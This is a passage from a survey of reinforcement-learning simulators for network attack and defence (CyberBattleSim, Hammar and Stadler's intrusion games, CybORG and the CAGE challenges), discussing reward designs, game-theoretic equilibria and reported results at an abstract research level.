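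The attacker's actions don't change the 0.12. Microsoft remarks that in a real company the random agent's many failed logins would quickly set off alarms, but in the simulator they only slow the agent down. The defender resembles the information-decay model, except that here the change always takes access away from the attacker.

An attacker trained against this defender can learn to act quickly and to hold more nodes than it needs. It can also learn to retake a reimaged node, because reimaging does not change passwords and a stored credential still works once the node is back online. It has no reason to learn stealth. The defender becomes less effective as the network grows. If it still checks two nodes every five steps on a network of 100, a node stays infected for over 400 steps on average.

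Reimaging takes a node offline, so the attacker also wins if availability falls below 80 per cent. If a reimaging takes 15 steps and availability is the share of nodes online, a defender that catches one node at each scan soon loses, because three scans fall within those 15 steps and leave three of the ten nodes offline at once. The rule is a crude way to represent the disruption a response causes, but without it the defender could reimage nodes with no penalty.

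C-CyberBattleSim's *Static Defenders*, part of the documentation for a newer version of the simulator, describes two additions for the attacker. An attacker that has achieved "defense evasion" on a node is not removed even if the defender detects it, and one that has established persistence regains control automatically when the node comes back online. Both give the attacker a reason to prepare for the defender, though its chance of being scanned still does not depend on how it behaves. The documentation warns that the attacker's problem is no longer Markovian with such a defender. This is true of what the attacker sees, but adding the number of steps until the next scan and the time until each offline node returns to the state would restore the Markov property.

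A second scripted mechanism randomly starts or stops services and adds or removes firewall rules after each attacker action. These changes can help or hinder the attacker. In Wang and colleagues' terminology, reimaging makes a scenario semi-dynamic, and the random changes make it dynamic.

### Decoys that stay where they are

Walter and colleagues added deception to ToyCTF a few months after its release. They used decoys, which look like real nodes but cannot be taken over, and honeypots, which are copies that an attacker can take over and that contain fake credentials and links to dummy machines. Honeypots occupy an intruder for longer but cost more to maintain. The experiment had no active defender, so it measured only the effect of the traps alone.

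The attacker earned 1,000 for each real node it controlled and 5,000 for winning. It lost 100 for touching a decoy or honeypot and 10 for using a fake credential. Walter and colleagues varied the number of traps from none to one for each of the nine real nodes, placing the first traps near the attacker's starting point. The percentages below are the shares of attacks that took over the whole network:

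| Attacker | With decoys | With honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Table-based Q-learning | 65 | 27 |
| Deep Q-learning | 59 | 19 |
| Random choice | 59 | 19 |
| Uses every credential as soon as it finds one | 0 | 0 |

Honeypots worked better than decoys, and traps worked better near the start of the attack path than near the end. When the defender had only one decoy, its position mattered. A decoy of the third or sixth node on the path affected table-based Q-learning, deep Q-learning and the credential-first attacker. A decoy of the first node also affected deep Q-learning. Walter and colleagues say these results were expected and describe the work as a check that the simulator can model deception.

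The tie between deep Q-learning and random choice suggests that the trained agent had learned very little about traps. It had an advantage a real intruder lacks, since a reward of −100 immediately identifies a node as fake. The traps also never moved, so a better learner could have memorised their locations. Walter and colleagues wanted to follow up with a defender that places traps in response to the attacker's movements.

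### Training both sides at once

Kunz and colleagues built a defender that learns. It can reimage a node, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. Its reward is the negative of the attacker's last reward, so its highest possible reward is zero. It must also keep 60 per cent of the network available, and breaking this rule brings a penalty of 5,000 and ends the episode. Attacker and defender took turns on ToyCTF for 300,000 steps, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

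The first attempt at joint training with PPO produced a weak attacker. It scored only 6 in 2,000 steps against the defender, but this was not evidence of a strong defender. It also scored 6 on a network with no defender, where an attacker trained alone scored 320. Early in training the defender kept breaking the availability rule, which ended the episode and sent the attacker back to the start. By the time the defender had learned to avoid this, the attacker had seen little beyond its first few nodes, and the defender could easily keep it there.

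Kunz and colleagues fixed this by keeping the 5,000 penalty but letting the episode continue. The jointly trained attacker then scored 96 against its defender. The final comparison, over 25 episodes for each pairing, gives these attacker scores:

| Attacker | No defender | Defender trained alone | Defender trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, trained alone | 321 | 127 | 99 |
| PPO, trained alone | 320 | not reported | 138 |
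| PPO, trained jointly | 118 | not reported | 96 |

A trained defender clearly helps, cutting the scores of the attackers trained alone by more than half. The evidence that joint training makes a better defender is weaker than Kunz and colleagues suggest. The scores of 127 and 99 have margins of error of 52 and 23, so their ranges overlap. The defender trained alone had also trained only against an attacker that acted at random, and it might have matched the jointly trained defender if it had faced a stronger one.

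The effect of joint training on the attacker is unclear, because Kunz and colleagues report two different scores for the jointly trained attacker on an undefended network. The score is 310 when they introduce the fix but 118 in the final comparison, and they do not explain the difference. Joint training did the attacker no harm if 310 is right, but the attacker lost most of its skill if the correct score is 118.

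The defender also had an unrealistic advantage because it could see exactly which nodes were infected. It never had to detect infections, deal with false alarms, or decide whether to take a node offline on suspicion alone. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker might do much better against a less informed defender. In early follow-up work, they also noticed that a defender trained against a PPO attacker did well against that attacker but poorly against one trained with A2C.

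### Reinforcement learning, evolution and tree search

Shashkov and colleagues gave their defender far less information. It knows the time, how often it has reimaged each node and whether each node is running, but not which nodes the attacker holds, so it has to learn where an attacker on this network usually is at a given time. It can only reimage one of the six nodes or do nothing, and a reimaged node stays offline for 15 steps in an episode of at most 100. Reimaging also transfers to the defender the rewards the attacker earned on that node since the last reimaging.

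They mainly asked which training method works best for each side. Besides A2C, they tested evolutionary strategies (ES), which randomly change a neural network's weights and keep the changes that score better. The simplest, (1+1)-ES, tries one variant at a time and replaces the current network with it if it scores better. Fitness-based ES moves the weights only part of the way toward the variant, depending on how much better it scored. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tests many variants and moves the weights to a weighted average of the best ones. Two other methods alternate A2C with one of the evolutionary strategies.

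To handle the 1,542 actions, the attacker's network chooses the type of action, the target, the source and the credential one after another, so no step has more than 15 options. This network has about 300,000 weights, compared with 900,000 for one that chooses everything at once. In a separate test, choosing in steps raised the attacker's average reward from 217 to 295.

Each method trained both sides for 24 hours. Every attacker then played every defender 100 times. Attackers and defenders also played against opponents that acted at random, and the attackers played without a defender.

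| Training method | Average reward as attacker | Average reward conceded as defender |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 349 | 296 |
| A2C with fitness-based ES | 345 | 189 |
| A2C with CEM | 340 | 233 |
| Fitness-based ES | 323 | 205 |
| CEM | 293 | 216 |
| (1+1)-ES | 98 | 300 |
| Random choice | 38 | 279 |
| No defender | – | 325 |

The best attackers scored too closely to rank, especially since Shashkov and colleagues trained each method only once. The defenders' results differ more. A2C's attacker scored highest, but its defender did worse than random choice. Shashkov and colleagues suggest that the game looks unstable from the defender's side, which may hurt A2C more than methods that only compare total scores. The best defender reduced the average attacker's reward from 325 to 189 using only well-timed reimaging.

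They tested tree search, in which an agent plays out possible sequences of moves before choosing one, on Connect 4 and on SNAPT, their own game with three devices, but not on CyberBattleSim. In SNAPT the attacker tries to compromise devices, while the defender hardens them or guesses which one the attacker has just taken. Both sides trained for an hour. The most successful attacker had trained with a version of AlphaZero, a tree-search method, that used an evolutionary update. It won 68 per cent of its games on average, compared with 62.5 per cent for the attacker trained with A2C. When every player could also search ahead during the games, they all did about equally well, and the untrained attacker won the most. Searching probably finds good moves in such a small game whatever the network has learned.

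The methods ranked differently in different games. (1+1)-ES was the strongest method in Connect 4 without search and the weakest for both attackers and defenders in CyberBattleSim. In SNAPT, some trained defenders beat random choice against one group of attackers but did worse than random against another. Shashkov and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents. Hammar and Stadler use game theory to address the same problem, looking for strategies that perform well against an opponent's best possible response.

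### Networks the agents have not seen

All of these agents trained and played on a single network, and Shashkov and colleagues say the agents' strategies would be ineffective on any other. Microsoft had already run a small test of transfer in 2021. An agent trained on a chain of four nodes did very well on a chain of ten, and the reverse also worked, provided the agent looked at a machine's properties instead of its number in the list. But the chains repeat one structure, so the ten-node network mostly required more of the same moves. A later study by Applebaum and colleagues used network variants with 4 to 17 hosts and found that abstract policies beat network-specific ones on new networks.

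One obstacle is that the original simulator builds its observations by listing the features of every node one after another, as C-CyberBattleSim's *DRL Agent Spaces* explains. The list depends on the order of the nodes and gets longer as the network grows, so a standard neural network needs a preset maximum size, with empty entries filling the unused space. *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025) points out that the actions have the same problem, and agents usually have to be retrained for every network.

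C-CyberBattleSim instead compresses the visible network into a fixed-length list of numbers that does not depend on the order of the nodes. It also uses a language model to represent each vulnerability as a list of numbers, as *Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026) describes. If similar vulnerabilities get similar numbers, an agent can make a sensible choice about one that was not in its training. Each action then specifies a source, a target, a vulnerability and the outcome the attacker wants, because many vulnerabilities allow several outcomes.

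C-CyberBattleSim also varies the training networks. The sample settings in its *Scenario Generation* section use 10 to 100 nodes with one to three services each, exploit success probabilities between 0.6 and 1, and firewall rules that appear with a probability of up to a third. According to its *POMDP Formulation* section, the attacker starts each episode from a randomly chosen node. StochNASim used the same kind of domain randomisation, but its model has fewer kinds of attack.

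*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing only a network's addresses can make a trained attacker fail. The study used NetSecGame, another simulator, to model a company network of 11 hosts. Attackers trained on five versions of the network that differed only in host and subnet addresses, then were tested on a sixth. The machines, services and firewall rules stayed the same, and no defender was active. Attackers whose policies depended on specific addresses broke down, while those that used an address-free description of the network transferred much better. Attackers allowed some extra training on the sixth version recovered part of their performance. Pretrained language models had the highest success rate, but they needed more computation for each decision and sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions.

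Ondřej and colleagues also doubt that success in CyberBattleSim is strong evidence of an ability to explore. The simulator's compact observations often include overall facts about the network that an intruder would have to work out, which makes the problem easier than it looks. The same issue arises for defenders. In *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, Dudman and Bull (2025) start from the complaint that many trained defenders need retraining whenever a network's size or layout changes.

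### The remaining criticisms

C-CyberBattleSim addresses the complaint about small networks most directly, by generating networks ten times the size of ToyCTF. It also makes the vulnerabilities less arbitrary by taking common services from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and their flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database. Software then infers each flaw's effects from its published description, so the scenario's author no longer has to write them by hand. This makes the mix of flaws realistic, but nobody runs the exploits, so the simulation cannot show whether they would work in practice. NASimEmu and PenGym attack real software, but on much smaller networks.

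Critics also object to CyberBattleSim's defence. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) describes the simulator as having no explicit, adaptive defender, only firewall rules, access controls and the placement of vulnerabilities. This overlooks the scan-and-reimage mechanism, though that mechanism does not adapt. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) argues that the simulator is too abstract to represent defensive responses faithfully. The learning defenders of 2023 meet the first objection because they can adapt, but Shashkov and colleagues point out that theirs cannot patch a compromised service, as a real security team often would. Both of C-CyberBattleSim's built-in defenders are still scripted.

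None of these versions models the initial break-in, which the simulator leaves out by design. *PenQuestEnv* (Eresheim, Gmeiner and colleagues, 2025) includes it, using a digital board game in which the attacker must first gather information and gain access. The attacker and defender play action cards on networks of 6 to 34 assets. Each card has a probability of success and a probability of detection, so a careful attacker can accept a lower chance of success to reduce the chance of being detected. The game is at least as abstract as CyberBattleSim. In one scenario that slightly favours the defence, a rule-based attacker won only 15.9 per cent of its games against a rule-based defender. Eresheim and colleagues warn that an agent trained against one such opponent may learn that opponent's particular weaknesses, as Kunz and colleagues saw when their defender met an unfamiliar attacker.

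## Hammar and Stadler's intrusion games: both sides trained against each other

A defender trained in CyberBattleSim did well against the attacker it had trained with and poorly against another kind. Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm have worked on this problem since 2020. Their first game used a network of only four nodes, and training sometimes cycled without converging. They then studied the narrower question of when a defender should intervene, because they could prove what good strategies for it look like.

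### A game on four nodes

*Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (Hammar and Stadler, 2020) models a network of four nodes: the attacker's computer, two intermediate nodes and a target that holds the data. Each node has four attack values, one for each type of attack, four matching defence values and a detection value. All run from 0 to a maximum $w$, which is 9 in the experiments. Only the attacker sees the attack values, and only the defender sees the defence and detection values.

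Each side takes one action per round. The attacker can scan a node, which reveals its defence and detection values, or raise one of its attack values by a point. The defender can raise one defence or detection value by a point. The attacker takes a node when an attack value exceeds the matching defence value, and can then see the node's neighbours. If an attack doesn't take the node, the defender detects it with probability $d/(w+1)$, where $d$ is the node's detection value. The attacker wins by taking the target, and the defender wins by detecting an attack. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1.

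Suppose a defence value stays at $v$. The attacker needs $v+1$ attacks, of which the first $v$ fail, so it gets through unseen with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac{d}{w+1}\Big)^{v}.$$

With $w=9$, $d=1$ and $v=2$, this is 0.9², or 0.81. One more point of defence lowers it to 0.9³, or 0.729, and one more point of detection lowers it to 0.8², or 0.64. Detection helps more here, but defence and detection are each useless without the other. If $d=0$, the defender never notices the attacker, however many attacks the attacker needs, and if $v=0$, the first attack succeeds.

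In the full game, the defence values rarely stay constant. A defender who correctly guesses both the node and the type of attack can add a point of defence every round, as fast as the attacker adds points of attack, so the attacker never compromises the node. Being predictable therefore hurts the attacker, and it also hurts the defender.

### Best response and equilibrium

Suppose both intermediate nodes have $d=1$ and $v=2$. The defender has one point of detection to add to either of them, and the attacker must choose a node without knowing where the point went. To keep the example small, count getting through that node as a win. The attacker's chances are then:

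| | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender strengthens left | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Defender strengthens right | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The game is zero-sum. If the attacker succeeds with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ and the defender's is $1-2p$.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If the defender always strengthens the left node, the attacker's best response is to attack the right node. The defender's best response is then to strengthen the right node, which sends the attacker back to the left, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

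A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. This game has only one, in which both sides choose at random with equal odds. The attacker then gets through with probability 0.725, for a payoff of 0.45. Game theorists call an equilibrium mixed if it needs random choices like these, and pure if it doesn't. Because the game is zero-sum, a defender who plays the equilibrium strategy, strengthening each node half the time, holds the attacker to 0.725 whatever the attacker does.

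### Training that settles and training that cycles

Hammar and Stadler first trained each side against an opponent that followed a fixed rule. The fixed defender always raised the lowest defence value on the network, and the fixed attacker always raised its highest attack value. The learning agent used PPO and chose a node, then an action on that node, so it had 4 options and then 5 instead of 20 at once. This two-step version beat ordinary PPO in every test.

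Training against the fixed opponents settled after about 500 iterations of 2,000 rounds each. The resulting policies were mostly deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation. The attacker scanned a neighbouring node, attacked its weak spot, and then did the same at the target. The defender hardened the target, patched weak spots elsewhere, and learned to defend wherever the attacker usually went next.

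Hammar and Stadler then trained both sides at the same time on three versions of the network, all with weak detection at the start. In the first version, every node had one weak spot among strong defences. In the second, only one of the two intermediate nodes had a weak spot. In the third, all the defences were weak. The attacker's share of wins settled after about 1,000 iterations in the first two versions. In the third, it swung up and down, and the swings grew over the 10,000 iterations.

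Hammar and Stadler attribute this to overfitting, where each agent adjusts so closely to its current opponent that it becomes weak against others. They had tried to prevent it by drawing some opponents from a pool of earlier policies, but this wasn't enough. The two-node example suggests why the third version is the hardest. When every node is equally weak, the attacker loses nothing by switching routes, so it can always respond well to whatever the defender has just learned. Two learners that each shift their odds a little towards the currently better choice can circle the 50–50 point without ever reaching it. Where training did settle, both policies were random, as the equilibrium requires.

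The game also has too many states to analyse directly. The paper puts the number at $(w+1)^{|\mathcal N|\,m(m+1)}$, where $|\mathcal N|$ is the number of nodes and $m$ the number of attack types, which gives $10^{80}$. This seems to be an error, since each node has $m$ attack values and $m+1$ defence and detection values, or $2m+1$ in all, so four nodes have $10^{36}$ states, which is still too many for an exact solution.

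### Deciding when to intervene

In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) had the defender decide only when to block the gateway that connects the network to the internet. Blocking it ends any intrusion but also cuts off the organisation's clients. The defender bases this decision on alerts from an intrusion detection system. This is an optimal stopping problem, from the branch of statistics that deals with when to end an uncertain process, such as when to sell an asset.

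The state records only whether an intrusion is under way. An intrusion starts with probability 0.2 in each 30-second step, and the attacker then follows a fixed script. The defender receives a reward of 10 for each step of normal service and −100 for each step of an intrusion. Blocking gives a reward of 100 during an intrusion and −100 otherwise.

Let $b$ be the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way. Blocking now is worth $100b-100(1-b)$, or $200b-100$. Waiting for one step and then blocking is worth

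$$(10-100b)+200\big(b+0.2(1-b)\big)-100=60b-50.$$

Blocking now is better once the defender's belief $b$ reaches 5/14, or about 0.357. This threshold is exact for a defender who receives no alerts, because its belief can only rise. That defender should block after two steps, when its belief is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. With alerts, the threshold is at least as high, because a quiet step lowers the belief and so gives the defender another reason to wait.

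The best policy has this form whatever the alerts look like. The value of blocking is a straight line in $b$, and so is the value of every plan that begins by waiting. The value of waiting is the highest of the waiting plans' lines at each point, which makes a curve that bends upwards. At $b=1$, waiting is worse than blocking. A curve that bends upwards and ends below a straight line can cross it only once, so the defender should wait below the crossing point and block above it.

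Hammar and Stadler trained the defender with PPO on running totals of alerts and failed or successful logins, without computing $b$. The learned policy was still close to a threshold policy, blocking with high probability once the alert total passed about 130. Its reward was close to the best possible, while a defender that blocked at the first alert acted too early in 80 per cent of episodes. The threshold was lower against an attacker that scanned the network more quietly.

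The weakness of this model is that intrusions start too often. An intrusion begins with probability 0.2 at each step, or after two and a half minutes on average. Intrusions are far rarer on a real network, so the same alerts would justify a much lower belief that one is under way, and a defender trained this way would keep cutting off its clients unnecessarily.

### Statistics from a digital twin

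To simulate this game, the researchers need to know how many alerts a network produces with and without an intrusion. They measure this on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network that runs the same software. Theirs has 31 devices, including web servers, databases and the intrusion detection system Snort. Simulated clients arrive at random and use the services, because ordinary clients also set off alerts.

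For the later version of the game, they ran the twin for 23,000 steps, equivalent to eight days, and recorded the total number of alerts in each step, weighted by priority. Then they fitted one probability distribution to the totals from steps with an intrusion and another to the totals from steps without. Both distributions lie mostly between 0 and 1,000, but very high totals are much more common during an intrusion. The simulator draws its alert totals from these distributions. Training happens in the simulator, where an action takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and the researchers then test the result on the twin.

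This is a clear improvement on the made-up success rates in most of the simulators described earlier. But the statistics describe the attacks the researchers ran on the twin, and an attacker using other methods would leave a different pattern of alerts.

### An attacker who also chooses the moment

In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) made the attacker a player that decides when to start the intrusion and when to abandon it. The defender now has seven actions and must take them in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates, through blocking suspicious addresses and traffic, to closing the gateway. The penalty for a false alarm is larger for later actions, and is seven times as large for closing the gateway as for revoking certificates. Each action raises the probability that the intrusion ends.

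As in the small game from *CSLE*, the attacker sees everything and the defender sees only the alerts, so the attacker can work out what the defender believes. Under certain assumptions, Hammar and Stadler prove that both sides' best responses are threshold strategies. The defender has one threshold for each remaining action. The thresholds rise as it uses up its actions, so it needs the most certainty before its last one, closing the gateway. The attacker doesn't start an intrusion, or abandons one already under way, if the defender is too likely to act.

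This makes the search much smaller, because the defender's strategy is now 7 numbers and the attacker's is 14. The training method is a form of fictitious self-play. In each round, each side learns a best response to the mixture of all the opponent's past strategies and adds it to its own mixture. In the two-node example, each side's best response would keep switching between left and right, but the overall frequency of each choice would approach one half. The 2020 agents trained mostly against the opponent's latest policy, which is why their strategies could cycle.

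Hammar and Stadler (2023) give the fullest account of the results in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*. They measured exploitability, the total amount the two sides could gain by each switching to a best response, which is zero at an equilibrium. Exploitability fell close to zero within about 100 rounds, both in the simulator and on the digital twin. A general-purpose method that doesn't use thresholds took much longer to improve.

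Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the trained defender, and three against a defender that acted whenever Snort had dropped 100 packets. The trained defender also blocked the most attack traffic, but it blocked slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule did. The fixed rules performed steadily worse as the attacker adapted. The attacker did best when the defender's belief was around 0.25, which is high enough to make the defender waste actions on false alarms but too low for it to act decisively.

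### What the proofs assume

The proof that an equilibrium exists needs only a finite game with discounted rewards. It doesn't show that training will find the equilibrium. The evidence for that is the low exploitability of the trained strategies. If the defender always knows whether an intrusion is under way, there is a pure equilibrium in which the defender would respond to an intrusion at once, so the attacker never starts one. With uncertain alerts, the trained strategies were randomized.

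The defender's guarantee covers every attacker that the model allows, but the attacker in the stopping game chooses only its timing. Once inside, it runs commands drawn at random from a list, so it can't look for a path to the database or pick the quieter of two attacks. The 2020 attacker, by contrast, chose where to go and what to try. Hammar and Stadler themselves call the stopping model simplistic because it leaves out the choice of action. To prove a theorem, they left out most of what makes an attacker a penetration tester.

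When the defender has several actions, its thresholds also depend on a property of the alerts called total positivity, which requires that a higher alert total always be stronger evidence of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler checked tens of millions of combinations in their fitted distributions and found that almost all satisfied the condition. They treat this as good enough, and it probably is for their twin, although the theorem requires all of them to satisfy it. An attacker who makes a network quieter than usual, for example by disabling its sensors, would break the condition. The attacker's thresholds need a different assumption, that the defender becomes more likely to act as its belief in an intrusion rises and always acts when it is certain.

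Because the game's reward is zero-sum, losses the defender inflicts on itself count as the attacker's gains, so even an attacker who never attacks earns reward from every false alarm.

### What later work added

Hammar's thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, extends the approach in several ways. One part divides the response problem for a large network into smaller ones, because the numbers of states and actions grow quickly with the number of nodes. In another, the attacker and defender learn during the game, each acting on a conjecture about the other that it keeps revising. Hammar writes that the thesis solves a previously unsolved problem by demonstrating an optimal response to intrusions on an IT infrastructure, in this case a digital twin.

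By 2026 the software had grown into a platform with 15 ready-made twins. *CSLE* reports tests on four tasks: controlling traffic, moving servers between network zones, restoring compromised copies of a service, and choosing how many copies to run. The second task adds some of what the stopping game lacked, because the defender chooses which servers to move or shut down as well as when. The twins for these tests had up to 64 hosts.

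Training converged on every task, and the trained strategies did only slightly worse on the twin than in the simulator. This small gap is good evidence that the fitted statistics describe the twin well, but not that the twin behaves like a company's live network. For safety reasons, Hammar has not tested the strategies on one. The trained strategies also clearly beat two fixed ones. One of these blocks traffic when the belief in an intrusion passes 0.75. The theory recommends this kind of threshold rule, so the poor result shows that performance depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

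*Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (2025) proves threshold results for both sides of a related game, in which the defender protects a system by changing its configuration. Hammar has also worked on methods that don't depend on such results. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) groups similar beliefs together and simulates future steps before each decision, and *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) uses a language model for the planning. In the newest ranges, language models play both sides.

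### A defender who commits first

In the two-node example, the attacker doesn't know where the extra point of detection is. If it finds out, it goes the other way and gets through with probability 0.81 instead of 0.725. If it learns only the odds, the defender loses nothing. A defender who has to commit first therefore does better to commit to odds, if it can, than to a visible arrangement. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) analyses both kinds of commitment and the game with simultaneous moves, and shows that the simultaneous game need not have a pure equilibrium. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know the defender's strategy from those who know only probabilities or nothing.

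Intruders can usually see a network's permissions. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts, computers and access rights on Windows networks, and the free tool BloodHound maps the routes through it from an ordinary account to the domain administrator, which has full control. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Environment to Minimize Learner's Achievable Reward* (Goel, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses such maps for a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first. The defender may remove five connections, for instance by revoking a login right. The attacker sees the result and tries to reach the administrator.

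Each connection has its own probability of failure and of detection, both about 0.1 on average. After a failure, the attacker can't retry that connection, as in Hoffmann's apply-once rule, but can continue from any node it holds. Detection ends the attack, which is also Hoffmann's view.

The attacker trains with PPO on 20 copies of the network at once, each with a different defensive plan. PPO's second neural network learns to estimate the attacker's chance of success from any situation, and the defender uses these estimates to score its own plans. At regular intervals, the defender creates new plans by swapping a few blocked connections or combining two existing plans. It keeps a new plan if its score is close to the best, and removes the plan that adds least variety to the collection. Variety helps because a plan that looks slightly worse against a half-trained attacker may turn out better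 later.

The table gives the trained attacker's success rate against the final plans, averaged over five runs and three ways of setting the probabilities:

| Computers in the network | Evolved, with variety | Evolved, best scores only | Greedy, one connection at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| 2,000 | 29.3% | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| 4,000 | 20.4% | 23.1% | 23.9% |

In a separate test on the two smaller networks, a trained attacker succeeded against randomly generated plans 52 and 48 per cent of the time, so the choice of connections matters a great deal. The new method's advantage over the same group's earlier one is much smaller, at 1.8 and 1.1 percentage points, and the earlier method produced the better plan in one of the six comparisons. The networks are synthetic because companies keep their real permission maps secret.

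Unlike the stopping game, this game has no theorem describing what a good defence looks like. Goel and colleagues cite a proof that computing either side's best strategy exactly is #P-hard, which in practice makes it impossible for large networks. The success rates are therefore those of one trained attacker, and a better attacker might find a route that this one missed. On the 1,000-computer network, their own attacker raised the success rate from the previous attacker's 51.3 per cent to 52.0 per cent, so the success rate against an unchanged defensive plan can rise when somebody trains a stronger attacker.

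## CybORG and the CAGE Challenges: trained defenders and the attackers used to test them

Hammar and Stadler's attacker adapts to the defender, but most researchers who train defenders use an attacker that follows a script. Much of this work uses CybORG, a simulator that Maxwell Standen and colleagues released in 2021, and the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions built on it. For several years, researchers ranked defenders mainly by their scores against the scripts that came with each challenge. In 2026, two groups tested leading defenders against stronger attackers, and most of the defenders lost six to ten times as many points.

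### Simulation, emulation and competition

CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym) has two modes, simulation and emulation. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) describes the simulation as a finite state machine. The network is always in one of a limited number of states, and it moves to another when an agent takes an action whose preconditions hold. The emulator uses virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, but it is closed source, so most outside researchers can use only the simulation.

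Each agent observes only what its tools could plausibly reveal. According to *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), the observation after an action gives the result (success, failure or unknown), followed by facts about individual hosts, such as their users, processes and open sessions.

A similar project, FARLAND, came from MITRE and the US National Security Agency. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, note that FARLAND makes training harder in stages and lets the defender reconfigure the network. FARLAND trains only defenders, whereas CybORG supports both attackers and defenders.

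The CAGE Challenges use CybORG mostly for defence. The organisers supply the attackers and competitors submit a defender. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the aim as developing a defender that can counter many different attackers. The first two challenges used a small company network, the third used a network of drones, and the fourth used a larger network with a team of five defenders.

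### One step of CAGE Challenge 2

The second challenge is still one of the most popular settings for training a single defender. It has 13 hosts in three subnets separated by firewalls. The first subnet contains five user hosts, the second contains three enterprise servers and the defender's own host, and the third contains the operational server and three other operational hosts. The attacker starts with access to one user host. Its main aim, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024), is to disrupt the operational server for as long as possible.

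The attacker has five kinds of action, which the designers took from the ATT&CK catalogue. It can look for hosts on a subnet, scan a host for services, exploit a service to gain ordinary access, and escalate to administrator access. The firewalls force it to repeat these steps on an enterprise server before it can reach the operational subnet. Once it controls the operational server, it can use its fifth action, Impact, at every step.

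The defender also has five kinds of action:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Monitor | watches the network for suspicious activity |
| Analyse | examines one host for signs of an intrusion |
| Decoy | starts a fake service on a host to attract the attacker |
| Remove | ends the attacker's ordinary access to a host, but fails against administrator access |
| Restore | returns a host to its original state, which ends any access but interrupts service |

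At each step, the attacker and the defender choose their actions, and a third agent simulates ordinary users. The defender then receives a 52-bit observation, with four bits for each host. Two of each host's bits indicate whether the attacker seems to have no access, ordinary access or administrator access.

The defender also receives a reward, which is never positive. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write it as

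$$r_t=-0.1\,(h_t-1)-s_t-\rho_t-10\,i_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the number of compromised hosts other than servers, and $s_t$ is the number of compromised servers. The 1 inside the bracket accounts for the attacker's starting point. $\rho_t$ is 1 if the defender restores a host and 0 otherwise, and $i_t$ is 1 if the attacker uses Impact and 0 otherwise.

These numbers determine which intrusions are worth ending. Restoring a host subtracts 1 from the reward once, while a compromised server subtracts 1 at every step, so restoring a server increases the total reward if the attacker would otherwise hold it for more than one further step. A compromised user host subtracts only 0.1 per step, so restoring it takes ten steps to make up for the penalty, unless the attacker is about to use it to enter a server. A defender that maximises this reward will therefore leave some intruders on user machines.

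### The attacker who knows the way and the attacker who explores

The challenge includes two scripted attackers. B_line starts with partial knowledge of the network and, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts with no such knowledge and tries to gain administrator access to every host in a subnet before moving to the next. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) compares this to a breadth-first search. B_line is quicker, so it gives the defender less time and evidence than Meander does, but it is also more predictable.

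The winner of the first challenge, which used the same network layout, did almost twice as badly against B_line. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports average scores over 100 steps of −8.09 against B_line and −4.58 against Meander. The third script, Sleep, does nothing, so the defender scored a perfect 0 against it. The organisers' average over all three attackers and over episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps is −2.8, or −4.2 without Sleep.

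The winners conclude that the attacker, on average, never compromised the operational server, because each step of compromise would have subtracted 10 from the score. The average score can't establish this, since using Impact five times in one episode out of ten would have lowered it by only 5.

Another defender shows a much larger difference. Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, ran it for 100 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker. A host was compromised at administrator level in 82 of the 10,000 steps against Meander, 903 against B_line, and 724 against RedSwitch, a script that starts as Meander and changes to B_line after a random number of steps.

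Competitors responded by specialising. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes a winning defender with one policy for each scripted attacker and a selector that chose between them. This makes sense for the competition, but it assumes that every attacker will resemble one of two known scripts. The paper's own defenders, trained on the challenge's scripts, did worse against a new attacker than against the scripted ones, even though the new attacker was less efficient.

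Mistakes in the simulator also affected what defenders learned. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in the second challenge, including an inconsistent reward and attacks that the simulated monitoring missed. It also provides a corrected version and a faster rewrite called MiniCAGE. Researchers therefore need to check which version produced a score before comparing it with another.

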